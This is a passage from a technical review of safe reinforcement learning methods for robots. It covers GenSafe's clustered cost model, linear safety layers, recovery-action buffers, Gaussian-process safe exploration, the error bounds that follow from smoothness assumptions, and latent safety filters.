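The size of the improvement is harder to judge because the main text gives it only in charts. For six of the eight tasks, the vertical axis starts above zero, which exaggerates the proportional differences. The unit is also unclear. For Button Level 1, the axis runs from 60 to 140 violations per epoch of 20,000 steps, or 3 to 7 per episode of 1,000 steps. Ji and colleagues measured an average cost of 151 per episode for PPO on the same task and set the limit at 25. The chart may therefore show averages per episode, despite its label. If the label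 is right, even the worst method was well within that limit.

GenSafe lowered the cost mainly early in training. The reduction was smaller on harder tasks such as Push, where the robot has to move a box among hazards. Rewards rose more slowly with GenSafe but ended at a similar level to those without it. Zhou and colleagues attribute the delay to the agent exploring less, because it stays in regions that the ROMDP rates as safe.

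This explanation does not establish how much of the safety gain came from accurate predictions. An agent that explores less will often collide less, even if its cells group states poorly. A test could assign states to cells at random, keep the thresholds and defaults the same, and adjust the assignments until the agent received as many corrections as before. If violations still fell by a similar amount, general caution would explain the result. Zhou and colleagues do not report such a test in the main text, and no other group appears to have replicated their results.

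### The comparison with a neural cost estimator

The version with a neural cost estimator is the closest test to this, and it hardly improved safety. This suggests that adding a correction step is not enough and that prediction quality matters.

The comparison does not show which part of the ROMDP produced its advantage. The two versions differ in the reduction to two dimensions, the division into cells, and the averaging within each cell. They probably also differ in how they treat unfamiliar actions. The ROMDP gives an untried pair a cost of 0.5, which blocks it if d_s follows the recommendation. A network trained mostly on safe steps tends to predict a cost near 0 for an unfamiliar action, which allows it. The advantage could come largely from this difference, so a network with a cautious default for unfamiliar inputs would make a fairer comparison.

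The result also depends on the network and its training. Unsafe steps are rare, so giving them more weight in training might help. To test whether the cells help, one could apply the same averaging and default cost to a grid over PCA coordinates, or average the costs of the nearest recorded states without forming cells.

Dalal and colleagues had more success with a plain network that took the state and action as inputs. In their early experiments, it corrected unsafe actions to safe ones. They abandoned it because it required a slow, sometimes unstable search at every step and a tuned penalty for each constraint. Their network had an easier task than the one in GenSafe's comparison, since it predicted continuous quantities, such as the distance to a wall, from data collected in advance.

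### The linear safety layer

The final method of Dalal and colleagues needs neither cells nor a search. It assumes that danger depends on a measurable quantity, the safety signal, that must stay below a limit C. In a data centre, the signal could be the temperature. The method predicts the next value of the signal from the current one:

next signal ≈ current signal + g(s) · a

The vector g(s), which a small neural network computes from the state, gives the effect of each control on the signal. The prediction can be a complicated function of the state, but for any given state it is linear in the action. The closest safe action therefore has an exact formula:

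a* = a − λ g(s), where λ = max( 0, [ current signal + g(s) · a − C ] / [ g(s) · g(s) ] )

For example, suppose the temperature is 26 degrees, the limit is 27, and g(s) is (2, 1). A proposed action of (1, 0.5) would raise the temperature by 2.5 degrees to 28.5. Here λ is 1.5 / 5 = 0.3, so the corrected action is (0.4, 0.2), which raises the temperature to exactly 27.

Unlike GenSafe's correction, this one changes smoothly with the proposed action and always reduces the predicted danger to the limit. The formula assumes that at most one constraint requires a correction at a time. This assumption may fail when a robot is in a corner, because steering away from one wall can bring it closer to the other. Dalal and colleagues report no problems near corners in their tasks, but suggest using the distance to the nearest wall as a single signal if problems occur.

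They tested the layer on four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the boundary. Over ten seeds per task, the agent with the layer never violated a constraint. An agent that was instead penalized for coming too close to the boundary kept violating the constraints at all six penalty distances they tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

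The record of zero violations depended on favourable conditions. The layer began correcting actions before the agent reached the real boundary, at a margin of 0.1 for a ball in a space of width 1, which left time to overcome inertia. Training g(s) beforehand also took 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, which the record excludes. The agent could still cross the boundary in those episodes, and each one ended when it did. Dalal and colleagues expect a real system to have a conservative backup controller that takes over at that point.

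Zhou and colleagues object that the layer needs a new data set for every task. For their comparison, they trained it on data that the agent collected while learning, and it prevented fewer violations than GenSafe. They attribute this to the difficulty of fitting an accurate linear model to so little data. Safety-Gymnasium's binary cost may also have contributed, since a linear model of it could give little warning if they used it as the safety signal. The comparison shows that GenSafe suits this setting better, but it does not show how the layer would perform with the distance to the nearest hazard as its signal.

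Dalal and colleagues also found that g(s) predicted the signal more accurately when they generated the training data by repeating one random action throughout each episode than when they chose a new action at every step, but the safety layer worked less well. A cost model needs data on varied actions to predict the effect of a correction, so a low error on the agent's usual actions does not guarantee that it can predict that effect. This also applies to the held-out error of GenSafe's cells.

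### Clustered recovery actions

Instead of costs, cells can store actions that have rescued the agent from danger. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) keeps a buffer of such actions. Its cost rises continuously from 0 for a safe state to 1 for a failure, and states at 0.5 or above count as dangerous. Whenever a single action takes the agent from a dangerous state to a safe one, the buffer stores that action, its reward and a set of state features.

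K-means regroups the stored states into clusters after every episode. When the agent is in danger, it finds the cluster that matches its current state. If the proposed action is among the recovery actions in that cluster, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it takes the recovery action with the highest reward. For continuous actions, a grid determines whether two actions count as the same.

Costs can vary within these clusters, but the same action must work throughout each one. A cluster that mixes states with a hazard on the left and states with a hazard on the right would fail, because the turn that avoids a collision in one case causes a collision in the other. Hsu and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing the features by hand. For a robot arm that must push a block without toppling it, for example, they use the block's vertical position and motion.

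The buffer records only successes, so an action that led to one recovery and nine failures appears once, and the agent will prefer it if its reward was the highest. Storing the failures as well would let the agent choose the most reliable action, much as GenSafe uses the average cost of a pair.

The table gives the total number of failures during training on six tasks, relative to the method with the most failures on each task. TRPO, like PPO, is a standard algorithm that ignores cost.

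| Task | TRPO | TRPO with buffer | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian with buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Push a box to a goal | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Avoid moving traps | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Push a block upright | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Turn a pen in the hand | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Turn an egg in the hand | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

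The buffer reduced failures in every comparison except PPO-Lagrangian on the pen task. The continuous cost probably explains part of the improvement, because it gives the agent a signal of danger before a failure. A binary cost would give no such signal, so the method would need an added danger zone to work on the standard Safety-Gymnasium hazards. Escaping a dangerous situation may also require several coordinated actions, but Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their buffer handles only one-step recoveries.

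They also varied the number of clusters, which GenSafe's main text does not do. With N stored recoveries, they tried N^(1/10), N^(1/3), N^(1/2) and N^(8/10) clusters, which for 10,000 recoveries would be about 3, 22, 100 and 1,585. The smallest number gave the highest failure rate on five of the six tasks. On the goal task, for example, it gave 0.56, compared with 0.43 to 0.45 for the others. The choice among the three larger numbers mattered little, changing the failure rate on any one task by at most 0.06. This result may not carry over to GenSafe, where more cells also mean fewer samples for each cost and transition.

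### Using known dynamics

GenSafe's main practical advantage is that it needs no prior knowledge of the robot or the task. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods relying only on data are often difficult to use in complex real settings. Methods that build in knowledge of the constraints and the robot's dynamics have already run on real robots, while GenSafe's experiments were all in simulation.

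The reduced model can also come from known dynamics. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies an agent that trains on a simplified model of a system, such as a drone, and then controls the full system without further training. The paper aims to guarantee that the full system will remain safe for a limited time. GenSafe has no comparable guarantee for its cells. Such a guarantee would require a bound on how much costs and transitions vary within a cell.

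## The smoothness assumption and the errors it bounds

An agent never visits every state in a cell, so limiting how much the cost can vary within the cell requires an assumption about the unvisited states. This smoothness assumption has at least three versions, which differ in how strict they are and in what they allow an agent to conclude.

### A limit on how fast the cost changes

The strictest version holds that for any two states s and s′ and any action a,

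|C(s, a) − C(s′, a)| ≤ L ‖s − s′‖

Here C is the expected cost, if chance plays a part, and L is the Lipschitz constant. With L = 2, two states 0.05 apart can differ in cost by at most 0.1. If a state has a cost of 0, every state within 0.25 of it has a cost of at most 0.5.

Data can show that a value of L is too small but cannot confirm that it is large enough. If the state and action fully determine the cost, two recorded states 0.05 apart with costs of 0 and 1 under the same action show that L is at least 20. Even if the steepest change in the data is 2 per unit of distance, the cost could change faster between samples. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at an edge has no finite L.

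### A probability of sharing a label

A weaker version of the smoothness assumption allows exceptions. In the quadcopter study, Zhou, Oguz and colleagues assume that the probability that two states have the same safety label on the real drone is inversely proportional to the Euclidean distance between them.

The probability that two states share a label cannot be literally inversely proportional to the distance between them. If it were 0.9 at a distance of 0.1, it would have to be 1.8 at half that distance. It would also approach zero for distant states, so they would almost always have opposite labels. That is impossible for three states that are all far apart, because there are only two labels and at least two of the states must share one.

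For distant states, the probability should instead approach the base rate of agreement. If a share q of all states is safe, two unrelated states agree with probability b = q² + (1 − q)². This is 0.82 when q is 0.9, and it never falls below 0.5. A formula with the right behaviour is

P(same label) = b + (1 − b) exp(−r/ℓ)

where r is the distance and ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades. The quadcopter method does not depend on the exact formula. Zhou, Oguz and colleagues use the assumption only to argue that if the simulator is right about one state, it is probably right about nearby ones. That argument also needs nearby states to have similar labels in the simulator.

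Their choice of plain Euclidean distance is a more practical problem. The drone's angles run from 0 to 2π, so a tilt of 0.05 radians one way is recorded as 0.05 and an equal tilt the other way as 6.23. The drone is almost level in both states, but the distance between them is at least 6.18.

This version of the assumption limits how many of a cell's states can have the less common label. Suppose that two states drawn at random from a cell have the same label 90 per cent of the time. If p is the share of states that are unsafe, the two states disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) = 0.1, so p is about 0.053 or 0.947. Either way, about 5 per cent of the cell's states have the less common label. But the assumption does not determine which states those are, so it cannot guarantee that any particular state is safe.

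### A prior over cost functions

A Gaussian process expresses smoothness through a kernel, a function that gives the assumed correlation between the values at two states. A common choice is

k(s, s′) = exp(−‖s − s′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The correlation is 0.88 at a distance of half the length scale ℓ, 0.61 at ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ. The model uses the recorded values to compute a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for every state. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows with distance from them.

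Guarantees based on this model usually assume that the true function has a limited norm, a measure of how sharply it varies relative to the kernel. For the kernel above, a norm of at most B implies a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ, so this assumption is no weaker than a Lipschitz bound. For example, a norm of 1 and a length scale of 0.5 give L = 2. The advantage of this approach is that the agent also gets an estimate of its uncertainty.

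Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, use this uncertainty to explore without entering unsafe states. Their agent measures a safety value that must stay above a threshold h, so high values are good, unlike with a cost. It starts from a few states that it knows to be safe. For every state, it computes the interval μ(s) ± √β σ(s), where β sets the level of caution, and takes the lower end, l(s). It then classifies a new state s as safe if some state s′ in the known safe set satisfies

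l(s′) − L ‖s − s′‖ ≥ h

With h = 0, L = 2 and a lower end of 0.5, every state within 0.25 counts as safe. If further measurements raise the lower end to 0.8, the radius grows to 0.4. The agent may enter a new state only if it can also reach that state through safe states and return afterwards. Among the safe states that could enlarge the safe set, it visits the one with the greatest uncertainty.

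Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds almost everything it can safely reach. The proof requires a finite set of states, known, deterministic transitions, and correct values for L and the norm. They call the task impossible without some regularity, for example when the safety function is discontinuous.

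On a 120 by 70 metre map of Mars divided into 1-metre squares, a simulated rover using the method explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the method used a stricter limit of 25. A version that ignored the need to return got stuck, while random exploration and a version without the safety constraint both attempted unsafe moves.

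The settings in this test were far less cautious than those in the proof, which requires

β = 2B + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ)

Here t is the number of measurements, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and γ_t is the most information that t measurements could provide. After 100 measurements with δ = 0.05, the interval would extend at least 363 standard deviations on each side, even if γ_t were only 1. Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, so their interval extends 1.4 standard deviations on each side, and they tuned the kernel's settings to the terrain. They also classified states directly from the intervals, without the Lipschitz constant. The rover's success shows that the approach can work on one map, but the theorem does not cover that experiment.

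*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) makes the same assumptions about safety and adds a reward that the agent must learn. The agent keeps a pessimistic set of states that are safe with high probability and an optimistic set of states that might be safe. It moves only within the pessimistic set, first expanding it and then searching it for reward. The safety constraint applies at every step, not just on average.

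Both methods share data between states without cells, because the kernel uses every measurement in the estimates for all nearby states. But both require a definition of "nearby" in advance. When the state has many dimensions, most states are far from all the data, and a Gaussian process's predictions there are little more than its prior, as happened in the quadcopter study.

### Two claims joined together

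Cell methods apply the assumption to the reduced space. In GenSafe, Zhou and colleagues assume that states and actions in the same cells have similar safety characteristics. The usual argument for this joins two claims:

- States that are close in the reduced space were also close in the original space.
- States that are close in the original space have similar costs.

Neither claim is enough by itself. Even if a drone's safety changes smoothly with its state, reducing that state to two velocities puts a level drone and an upside-down one with the same velocities at the same point. A reduction that preserved every distance would still place a robot just inside a hazard next to one just outside it.

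Suppose that two states at a distance r on the map are at most Kr + η apart in the original state space, where K measures how much the map shrinks distances and η allows for states that the map places together by mistake. If the cost has Lipschitz constant L, their costs differ by at most L(Kr + η). With L = 2, K = 1 and r = 0.1, this limit is 0.2 if η is 0 but 1.2 if η is 0.5, which is useless for costs between 0 and 1.

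The first claim requires close points to come from close states, but a smooth encoder only guarantees that close states map to close points. In general, a continuous reduction cannot ensure what the claim requires. For example, if the states fill a ball in three or more dimensions, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem implies that any continuous map to two dimensions gives some pair of opposite points on the ball's surface the same coordinates. t-SNE adds further distortions.

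A cell method needs the cost to depend smoothly on the reduced coordinates. The two claims together are one way to establish this, and a reduction that discards only information irrelevant to the cost is another. For example, a reduction that discards only the position of a distant button groups states that were originally far apart, but their hazard costs are still the same.

The quadcopter study by Zhou, Oguz and colleagues does not derive an error bound for its cells from its assumption about safety labels either. That assumption concerns distances between the original states, whereas the study's map is based on the similarity of recovery trajectories. The researchers simply assume that the probability of safety is constant within each grid cell. They estimate a probability rather than a yes or no because, as they acknowledge, states with different safety can share a reduced state.

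### How wrong a cell's cost can be

If the Lipschitz version does hold, it limits the error of a cell's cost estimate. Take one cell and one action, with costs between 0 and 1. The agent has recorded costs c_1, …, c_n at states s_1, …, s_n in the cell, and its estimate ĉ is their average. Let D be the cell's diameter, the largest distance between any two of its states. For any state s in the cell, the error has two parts:

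|ĉ − C(s, a)| ≤ |ĉ − (1/n) Σ_i C(s_i, a)| + |(1/n) Σ_i C(s_i, a) − C(s, a)|

The last part of the error comes from using other states to predict the expected cost at s. Each visited state is at most D away from s, so its expected cost differs from that of s by at most LD, and so does the average of these expected costs.

The other part comes from chance in the recorded costs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, it exceeds t with probability at most 2 exp(−2nt²). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

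|ĉ − C(s, a)| ≤ LD + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With L = 2, D = 0.1, n = 200 and δ = 0.05, the smoothness term is 0.2 and the chance term is 0.10, so the estimate is within 0.30 of the true cost for every state in the cell. With 22 samples, the average number in GenSafe with nine action cells, the chance term alone is 0.29. With two samples it is 0.96, almost the full range of possible costs.

The chance term assumes that the random parts of the recorded costs are independent, that n does not depend on them, and that the cell's borders were drawn without using these costs. GenSafe's clustering meets the last condition because it does not use costs, but adaptive splitting meets it only if it estimates the costs from new data. The visited states do not have to be independent or typical of the cell, because LD allows for any selection of them. If the state and action determine the cost exactly, the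 chance term is zero.

The bound applies to one cell and one action. Covering 100 cells at once with the same confidence requires dividing δ by 100, which raises the chance term from 0.10 to 0.14. If the samples come from a whole action cell, D must also include the distances between its actions.

A diameter of 0.1 is very small for a state with 76 readings. If each reading runs from 0 to 1, shifting all of them by 0.0115 moves the state by 0.1. L and D also have to refer to the same space, because multiplying a Lipschitz constant for the original readings by a cell's width on a t-SNE map produces a meaningless number.

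### The cost of dimensions

Smaller cells reduce LD but leave fewer samples in each, which increases the chance term. Suppose that N samples are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and that the cells are cubes of width w. There are w^−d cells with N w^d samples each. Ignoring constants, the two terms are w and 1/√(N w^d). They balance when

w = N^(−1/(d+2))

and the total error is of the same order. Halving this error takes 2^(d+2) times as much data. The table gives the factor for GenSafe's first 20,000 samples. The quadcopter's state has 12 dimensions, and the objects in the Button task have 24 coordinates relative to the robot.

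| Dimensions | N^(−1/(d+2)) for N = 20,000 | Increase in data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 16 times |
| 3 | 0.14 | 32 times |
| 12 | 0.49 | 16,384 times |
| 24 | 0.68 | 67 million times |
| 76 | 0.88 | 3 × 10^23 times |

In two dimensions, the balance gives about 141 cells with 141 samples each, close to the 100 cells that Zhou and colleagues chose. With L = 2 and 95 per cent confidence for a single cell, including the constants raises the smallest possible bound from 0.08 to 0.33. In 76 dimensions, the cells would be almost as wide as the whole cube, and the bound would be many times larger than the range of possible costs.

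The relevant d is the number of dimensions that the states fill, which may be much smaller than the number of readings. Methods that place their cells where the data are benefit from this even without dimensionality reduction.

Reducing the state to two dimensions gives the better rate only if the two coordinates keep the information that determines the cost. If two states have the same coordinates but costs of 0 and 1, any single estimate is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. More data reduces the factor of 0.08 but not this error, which supports GenSafe's rule of switching off the correction later.

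### From one step to the cost return

Errors in the cells' costs and transitions also affect the predicted cost return. Suppose that the policy depends only on the cell, so that it treats all states in a cell alike. Let ε_C be the largest error in the expected cost of any state and action. Let ε_T be the largest summed absolute error in next-cell probabilities:

ε_T = max over s, a of Σ_x′ | P(x′ | s, a) − T(x, u, x′) |

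where P is the true probability that the next state falls in cell x′, and x and u are the cells of s and a. If the true chances of staying and leaving are 0.90 and 0.10 and the model has 0.85 and 0.15, the summed error is 0.1.

Let E be the largest difference between a state's true cost return and the model's prediction for its cell. It has three sources. The next cost contributes at most ε_C. The cost returns of the states that follow are wrong by at most E, which the discount reduces to γE. The wrong next-cell probabilities contribute the rest. Only half of ε_T is misplaced probability, since every excess in one cell matches a shortfall elsewhere, and moving probability between cells changes the prediction by at most the full range of cost returns, 1/(1 − γ). Therefore

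E ≤ ε_C + γE + γε_T / (2(1 − γ))

and solving for E gives

E ≤ ε_C / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

With ε_C = 0.05, ε_T = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the two terms of the bound are 0.5 and 4.5, so the prediction could be wrong by as much as 5 when the highest possible cost return is 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 500, although no cost return can exceed 100.

This is a form of the simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the lemma's error bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and that errors in the reward (here, the cost) matter less than errors in the transitions.

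Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show why the bound can exceed the possible range. It assumes that the model misplaces a further ε_T/2 of the probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. In fact, at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t of the probability is still in the right place after t steps. Using this, they prove a bound that no other can improve on:

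E ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_C) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

In the example, this bound is 3.4 out of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 84 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. The proof that the bound is tight carries over easily to a safety problem in which a robot is stuck in a hazard and incurs a cost of 1 at every step for ever. The model predicts a cost of 0.95 and a 5 per cent chance per step of escaping to a safe cell. At γ = 0.99, the true cost return is 100, but the model predicts 16 because both small errors lower its estimate at every step.

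An ε_T of 0.1 is also optimistic. If an action leads to five cells with equal probability, chance alone produces an average summed error of about 0.11 with 200 samples and 0.34 with 22.

Differences between states in the same cell can be much worse. Suppose a cell is 0.1 wide and the robot moves 0.01 to the right at each step. A robot in the last tenth of the cell always leaves on the next step, and a robot anywhere else always stays. If visits are evenly spread, the model gives every state a 10 per cent chance of leaving. For a robot in the last tenth, the summed error is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, even though the motion is smooth. Halving the cell width would reduce it only to 1.6. The model correctly predicts the average crossing time of ten steps, so its predictions may still be useful. But with errors this large, even Lobel and Parr's bound allows an error of 9 out of 10 at γ = 0.9.

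GenSafe's policy also violates the starting assumption, because its neural network can choose different actions for different states in the same cell. If the action probabilities have a summed error of up to ε_π, the simulation-lemma bound increases by ε_π / (2(1 − γ)²), which is 5 when ε_π is 0.1 and γ is 0.9.

In *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control*, Asadi, Abel and Littman (2020) train a network to group states in which a good policy acts similarly. They link the loss in value to how much that policy differs from one that depends only on the cell. This grouping suits a policy that chooses actions by cell, but states that call for the same action can still differ in safety cost.

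### Correcting one action at a time

GenSafe corrects single actions to limit the build-up of prediction errors. The error in the immediate-cost constraint is at most ε_C, or 0.05 in the example. The constraint on the cost return still depends on long predictions, so its error bound is the same as before, 5 out of 10 at γ = 0.9.

Correcting one action has other advantages. The robot observes its real state again at the next step, so it does not have to follow a plan based on a wrong prediction. Lobel and Parr also show that the policy that looks best in the model can be worse than the true best policy by up to twice the prediction error. However, GenSafe compares each prediction with a fixed threshold. If the model underestimates every cost return by 2, it still ranks the actions correctly, but GenSafe accepts actions that it should reject.

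A shorter prediction would reduce the error directly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses the simple rule that the misplaced probability grows by at most the one-step error at each step, up to a maximum of 1. Adding up costs over H steps without a discount then gives an error of at most

H ε_C + H(H − 1) ε_T / 4

With the same values of ε_C and ε_T, the error bound is 0.75 out of 5 for five steps, 2.75 out of 10 for ten and 10.5 out of 20 for twenty. But a five-step prediction would miss a hazard that the robot reaches in ten steps.

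*Predict the Reward, Not the World* also analyses predicting the final outcome without simulating the steps in between. If every such prediction is within ε_w of the truth, choosing the option with the best prediction loses at most 2ε_w, however many steps the outcome takes. A cell method could similarly average the cost returns recorded from each cell, which would remove the transition model and its errors. However, a recorded cost return depends on the policy that produced it, so the agent would need new data after each policy update.

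## When nearby states have different costs

The error bound for a cell is the Lipschitz constant L times the cell's diameter. It is useful only if L is finite and the distance between two states reflects the difference in their danger. In many tasks at least one of these conditions fails, and the right remedy depends on the cause.

### Jumps at a boundary

With a binary cost, two states on opposite sides of a hazard's edge have costs of 0 and 1, however close together they are. Suppose a unit square contains a circular hazard of radius 0.2, and a 10 by 10 grid divides the square into cells 0.1 wide. The hazard is 0.4 wide, so on average four vertical and four horizontal grid lines run through it. The hazard's edge crosses each of these lines twice and enters a new cell at each crossing, so about 16 of the 100 cells are mixed, meaning they contain states with both costs. On a 100 by 100 grid,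 40 lines run through the hazard in each direction, and about 160 of the 10,000 cells are mixed.

On the coarse grid, about 22 cells touch the hazard, so roughly three quarters of those are mixed. On the fine grid, 12 per cent of the cells that touch the hazard are mixed. An agent that avoids every cell containing part of the hazard loses 10 per cent of the safe floor on the coarse grid and 0.9 per cent on the fine one.

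A finer grid shrinks the area where the estimates are wrong, but it doesn't reduce the largest error. In every mixed cell, the estimate is still wrong by at least 0.5 for some states. With 20,000 samples, the finer grid also has two samples per cell instead of 200, although adaptive splitting would use the samples more efficiently.

Another remedy is to replace the jump with a ramp. If the cost falls steadily from 1 at the rim to 0 at a distance of 0.2 from it, L is 5. Costs within a cell then differ by at most 0.71 on the coarse grid and 0.07 on the fine one, and the robot gets a warning before it reaches the hazard. But 43 per cent of the safe floor now has a cost above zero, and the total cost no longer counts violations, so a limit of 25 no longer corresponds to 25 unsafe steps per episode.

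A safety margin keeps the cost binary but enlarges the hazard. If the margin is as wide as a cell's diagonal, one visited state outside the enlarged hazard shows that the whole cell is clear of the real hazard. On the coarse grid, this margin is 0.14 and puts 28 per cent of the safe floor off limits, compared with 2 per cent on the fine grid.

Ramps and margins both require a measured distance to the hazard, but often the agent has only labels. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues studied a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A person can easily label a camera image as a spill, but can't say how close the bag is to spilling. The output of a network trained on such labels jumps at the boundary and is almost flat elsewhere. A shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, then gives nearly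 every action the same high score until it is too late to choose a better one. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) also favors a signed safety function over a classifier, because the signed function's slope remains informative near the boundary.

Nakamura and colleagues create a ramp from the same labels by adding a gradient penalty. During training, they draw straight lines between safe and failed states and penalise the network when the rate at which its output changes along them differs from a chosen value. On a simulated car with two round obstacles, this reduced the largest change in a single step from 1.2 to 0.17 with no loss of accuracy. The shield's average change to the car's steering fell from 1.3 to 1.1, a small drop compared with standard deviations of about 1.

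The effect on the real arm was clearer. Without a shield, the arm spilled the sweets in 62 per cent of trials and lifted the bag safely in the other 38 per cent. Nakamura and colleagues found that their shield prevented every spill with or without the penalty, but the arm lifted the bag safely in 80 per cent of trials with the penalty and 38 per cent without it, and stalled in the rest. How steeply the score changes depends on how the network encodes the images, so a given score does not correspond to any known physical distance from a spill.

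Smooth functions can also fit a real edge poorly. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), a simulated quadcopter has to avoid the frame of a gate. A network built from sine waves produced ripples in its safety values and did not match the true values near the gate. A network built from straight pieces handled the edge better, but the two were also trained differently, and the evidence for this point is plots.

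### Small differences with large consequences

Sometimes states on either side of a boundary have the same immediate cost. Suppose a robot is 0.5 metres from a wall and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. If it is moving towards the wall at 0.99 metres per second, it can stop a centimetre short. At 1.01 metres per second, it hits the wall at 0.14 metres per second. Both states have an immediate cost of 0, but only the second leads to a collision, so a cell covering speeds from 0.9 to 1.1 metres per second contains states with different cost returns.

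Grading the cost by severity helps only if the designer measures severity with a quantity that rises gradually. The impact speed is √(v² − 1), which rises infinitely steeply at v = 1, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The impact energy is proportional to v² − 1 and rises gradually. But light collisions then have a cost near zero, which is wrong for a robot that must not touch the wall at all.

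Even without collisions, a cost return can be much steeper than the cost. Suppose that, under the current policy, two states a distance r apart lead to next states at most L_f r apart. Their costs differ by at most L_C r now, γ L_f L_C r after one step, and so on. Adding up the series gives

L_V ≤ L_C / (1 − γ L_f)

where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of the cost return. With γ = 0.99 and L_f = 1, the cost return can be 100 times as steep as the cost. If small differences grow by slightly more than 1 per cent per step, γ L_f exceeds 1 and there is no bound at all.

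Nakamura and colleagues prove a similar result for a different quantity, the smallest safety margin on the path ahead. If L_ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the margin, then

L_V ≤ L_ℓ × max( 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γ L_f) )

again provided that γ L_f is below 1. With L_f = 1, this value is no steeper than the margin itself. An agent that predicts its closest approach to danger can therefore have much smoother predictions than one that adds up costs. In exchange, it loses track of how often and for how long harm occurs, so it cannot check the limit in a CMDP.

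Contact with objects violates the condition on L_f. For example, a gripper that closes a millimetre too early leaves behind a cup it would otherwise have picked up. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, explains that the equations of motion switch abruptly between free movement, impact, sticking and sliding. A single smooth safety function therefore often fails when the type of contact changes.

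Two studies imposed smoothness on such tasks during training. Both estimate the effort needed to reach a goal, which, like the cost return, is a sum of future costs, and both test a regulariser that pushes this estimate to change at a fixed rate with distance. In *Physics-informed Value Learner for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the regulariser gave the best results on the hardest maze tasks but no consistent benefit when the robot had to move a ball or other objects. *Physics-informed Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning under Hybrid Contact Dynamics* (2026) compares the estimates with a known solution. When the robot was not holding the object, the regulariser distorted how the estimate varied with the object's position. A network with no regulariser recovered the correct shape, as did one whose regulariser accounted for the contact dynamics.

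The corresponding remedy for a cell method is to keep separate cells for each type of contact. This requires a sensor that detects contact, and it divides the samples among more cells.

Another approach is to include later harm in the current action's label. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses a simulated ball that moves through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. It labels an action hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block during that action or the ten braking actions that follow. Under such a label, the robot travelling at 1.01 metres per second gets a cost of 1 while it is still half a metre from the wall, so the agent doesn't need to predict far ahead. The cost still jumps, but now at the point where braking can no longer prevent a collision. Producing the labels requires a backup controller and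 a test, for each action, of whether that controller succeeds.

### Missing information

Two states with different costs can produce the same observation. For example, a single camera image of a robot near a wall does not show whether the robot is moving toward the wall or backing away from it. Dividing the observations into smaller cells cannot separate such states.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this on a real robot arm. In one task, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift the pan before the wax passes 72 degrees. The shields relied on world models, networks that learn to predict what the robot will observe after its actions. The shield lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials with an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, but failed in 17 with the ordinary camera alone.

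In their other task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill only after it has happened. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once. On recorded data, however, both models classified about 98 per cent of outcomes correctly, so a standard accuracy test would hardly have revealed the problem.

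To detect missing information, Kim and colleagues estimate how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an observation removes. In the wax task, the estimate was 22 per cent for the ordinary camera and 80 per cent for the infrared one, although their accuracies were much closer, at 87 and 97 per cent. The estimate is a lower bound that depends on a simple linear classifier, so it can also be low because the classifier failed to use information in the observation.

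An observation history can recover some hidden variables, such as velocity from two successive images. But combining two observations of 76 readings each gives 152 dimensions, and combining four gives 304, which makes the data sparser and distances more misleading. A history also does not help if nothing in it depends on the hidden variable. For example, earlier pictures of a closed, opaque bottle do not show how full it is.

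Extra sensors can help even if the robot has them only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct both ordinary and infrared images from ordinary images alone. Its shield lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But the ordinary images contained little information about temperature, so this shield acted earlier, and at more variable temperatures, than the one with an infrared camera. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it hadn't learned when lifting was necessary.

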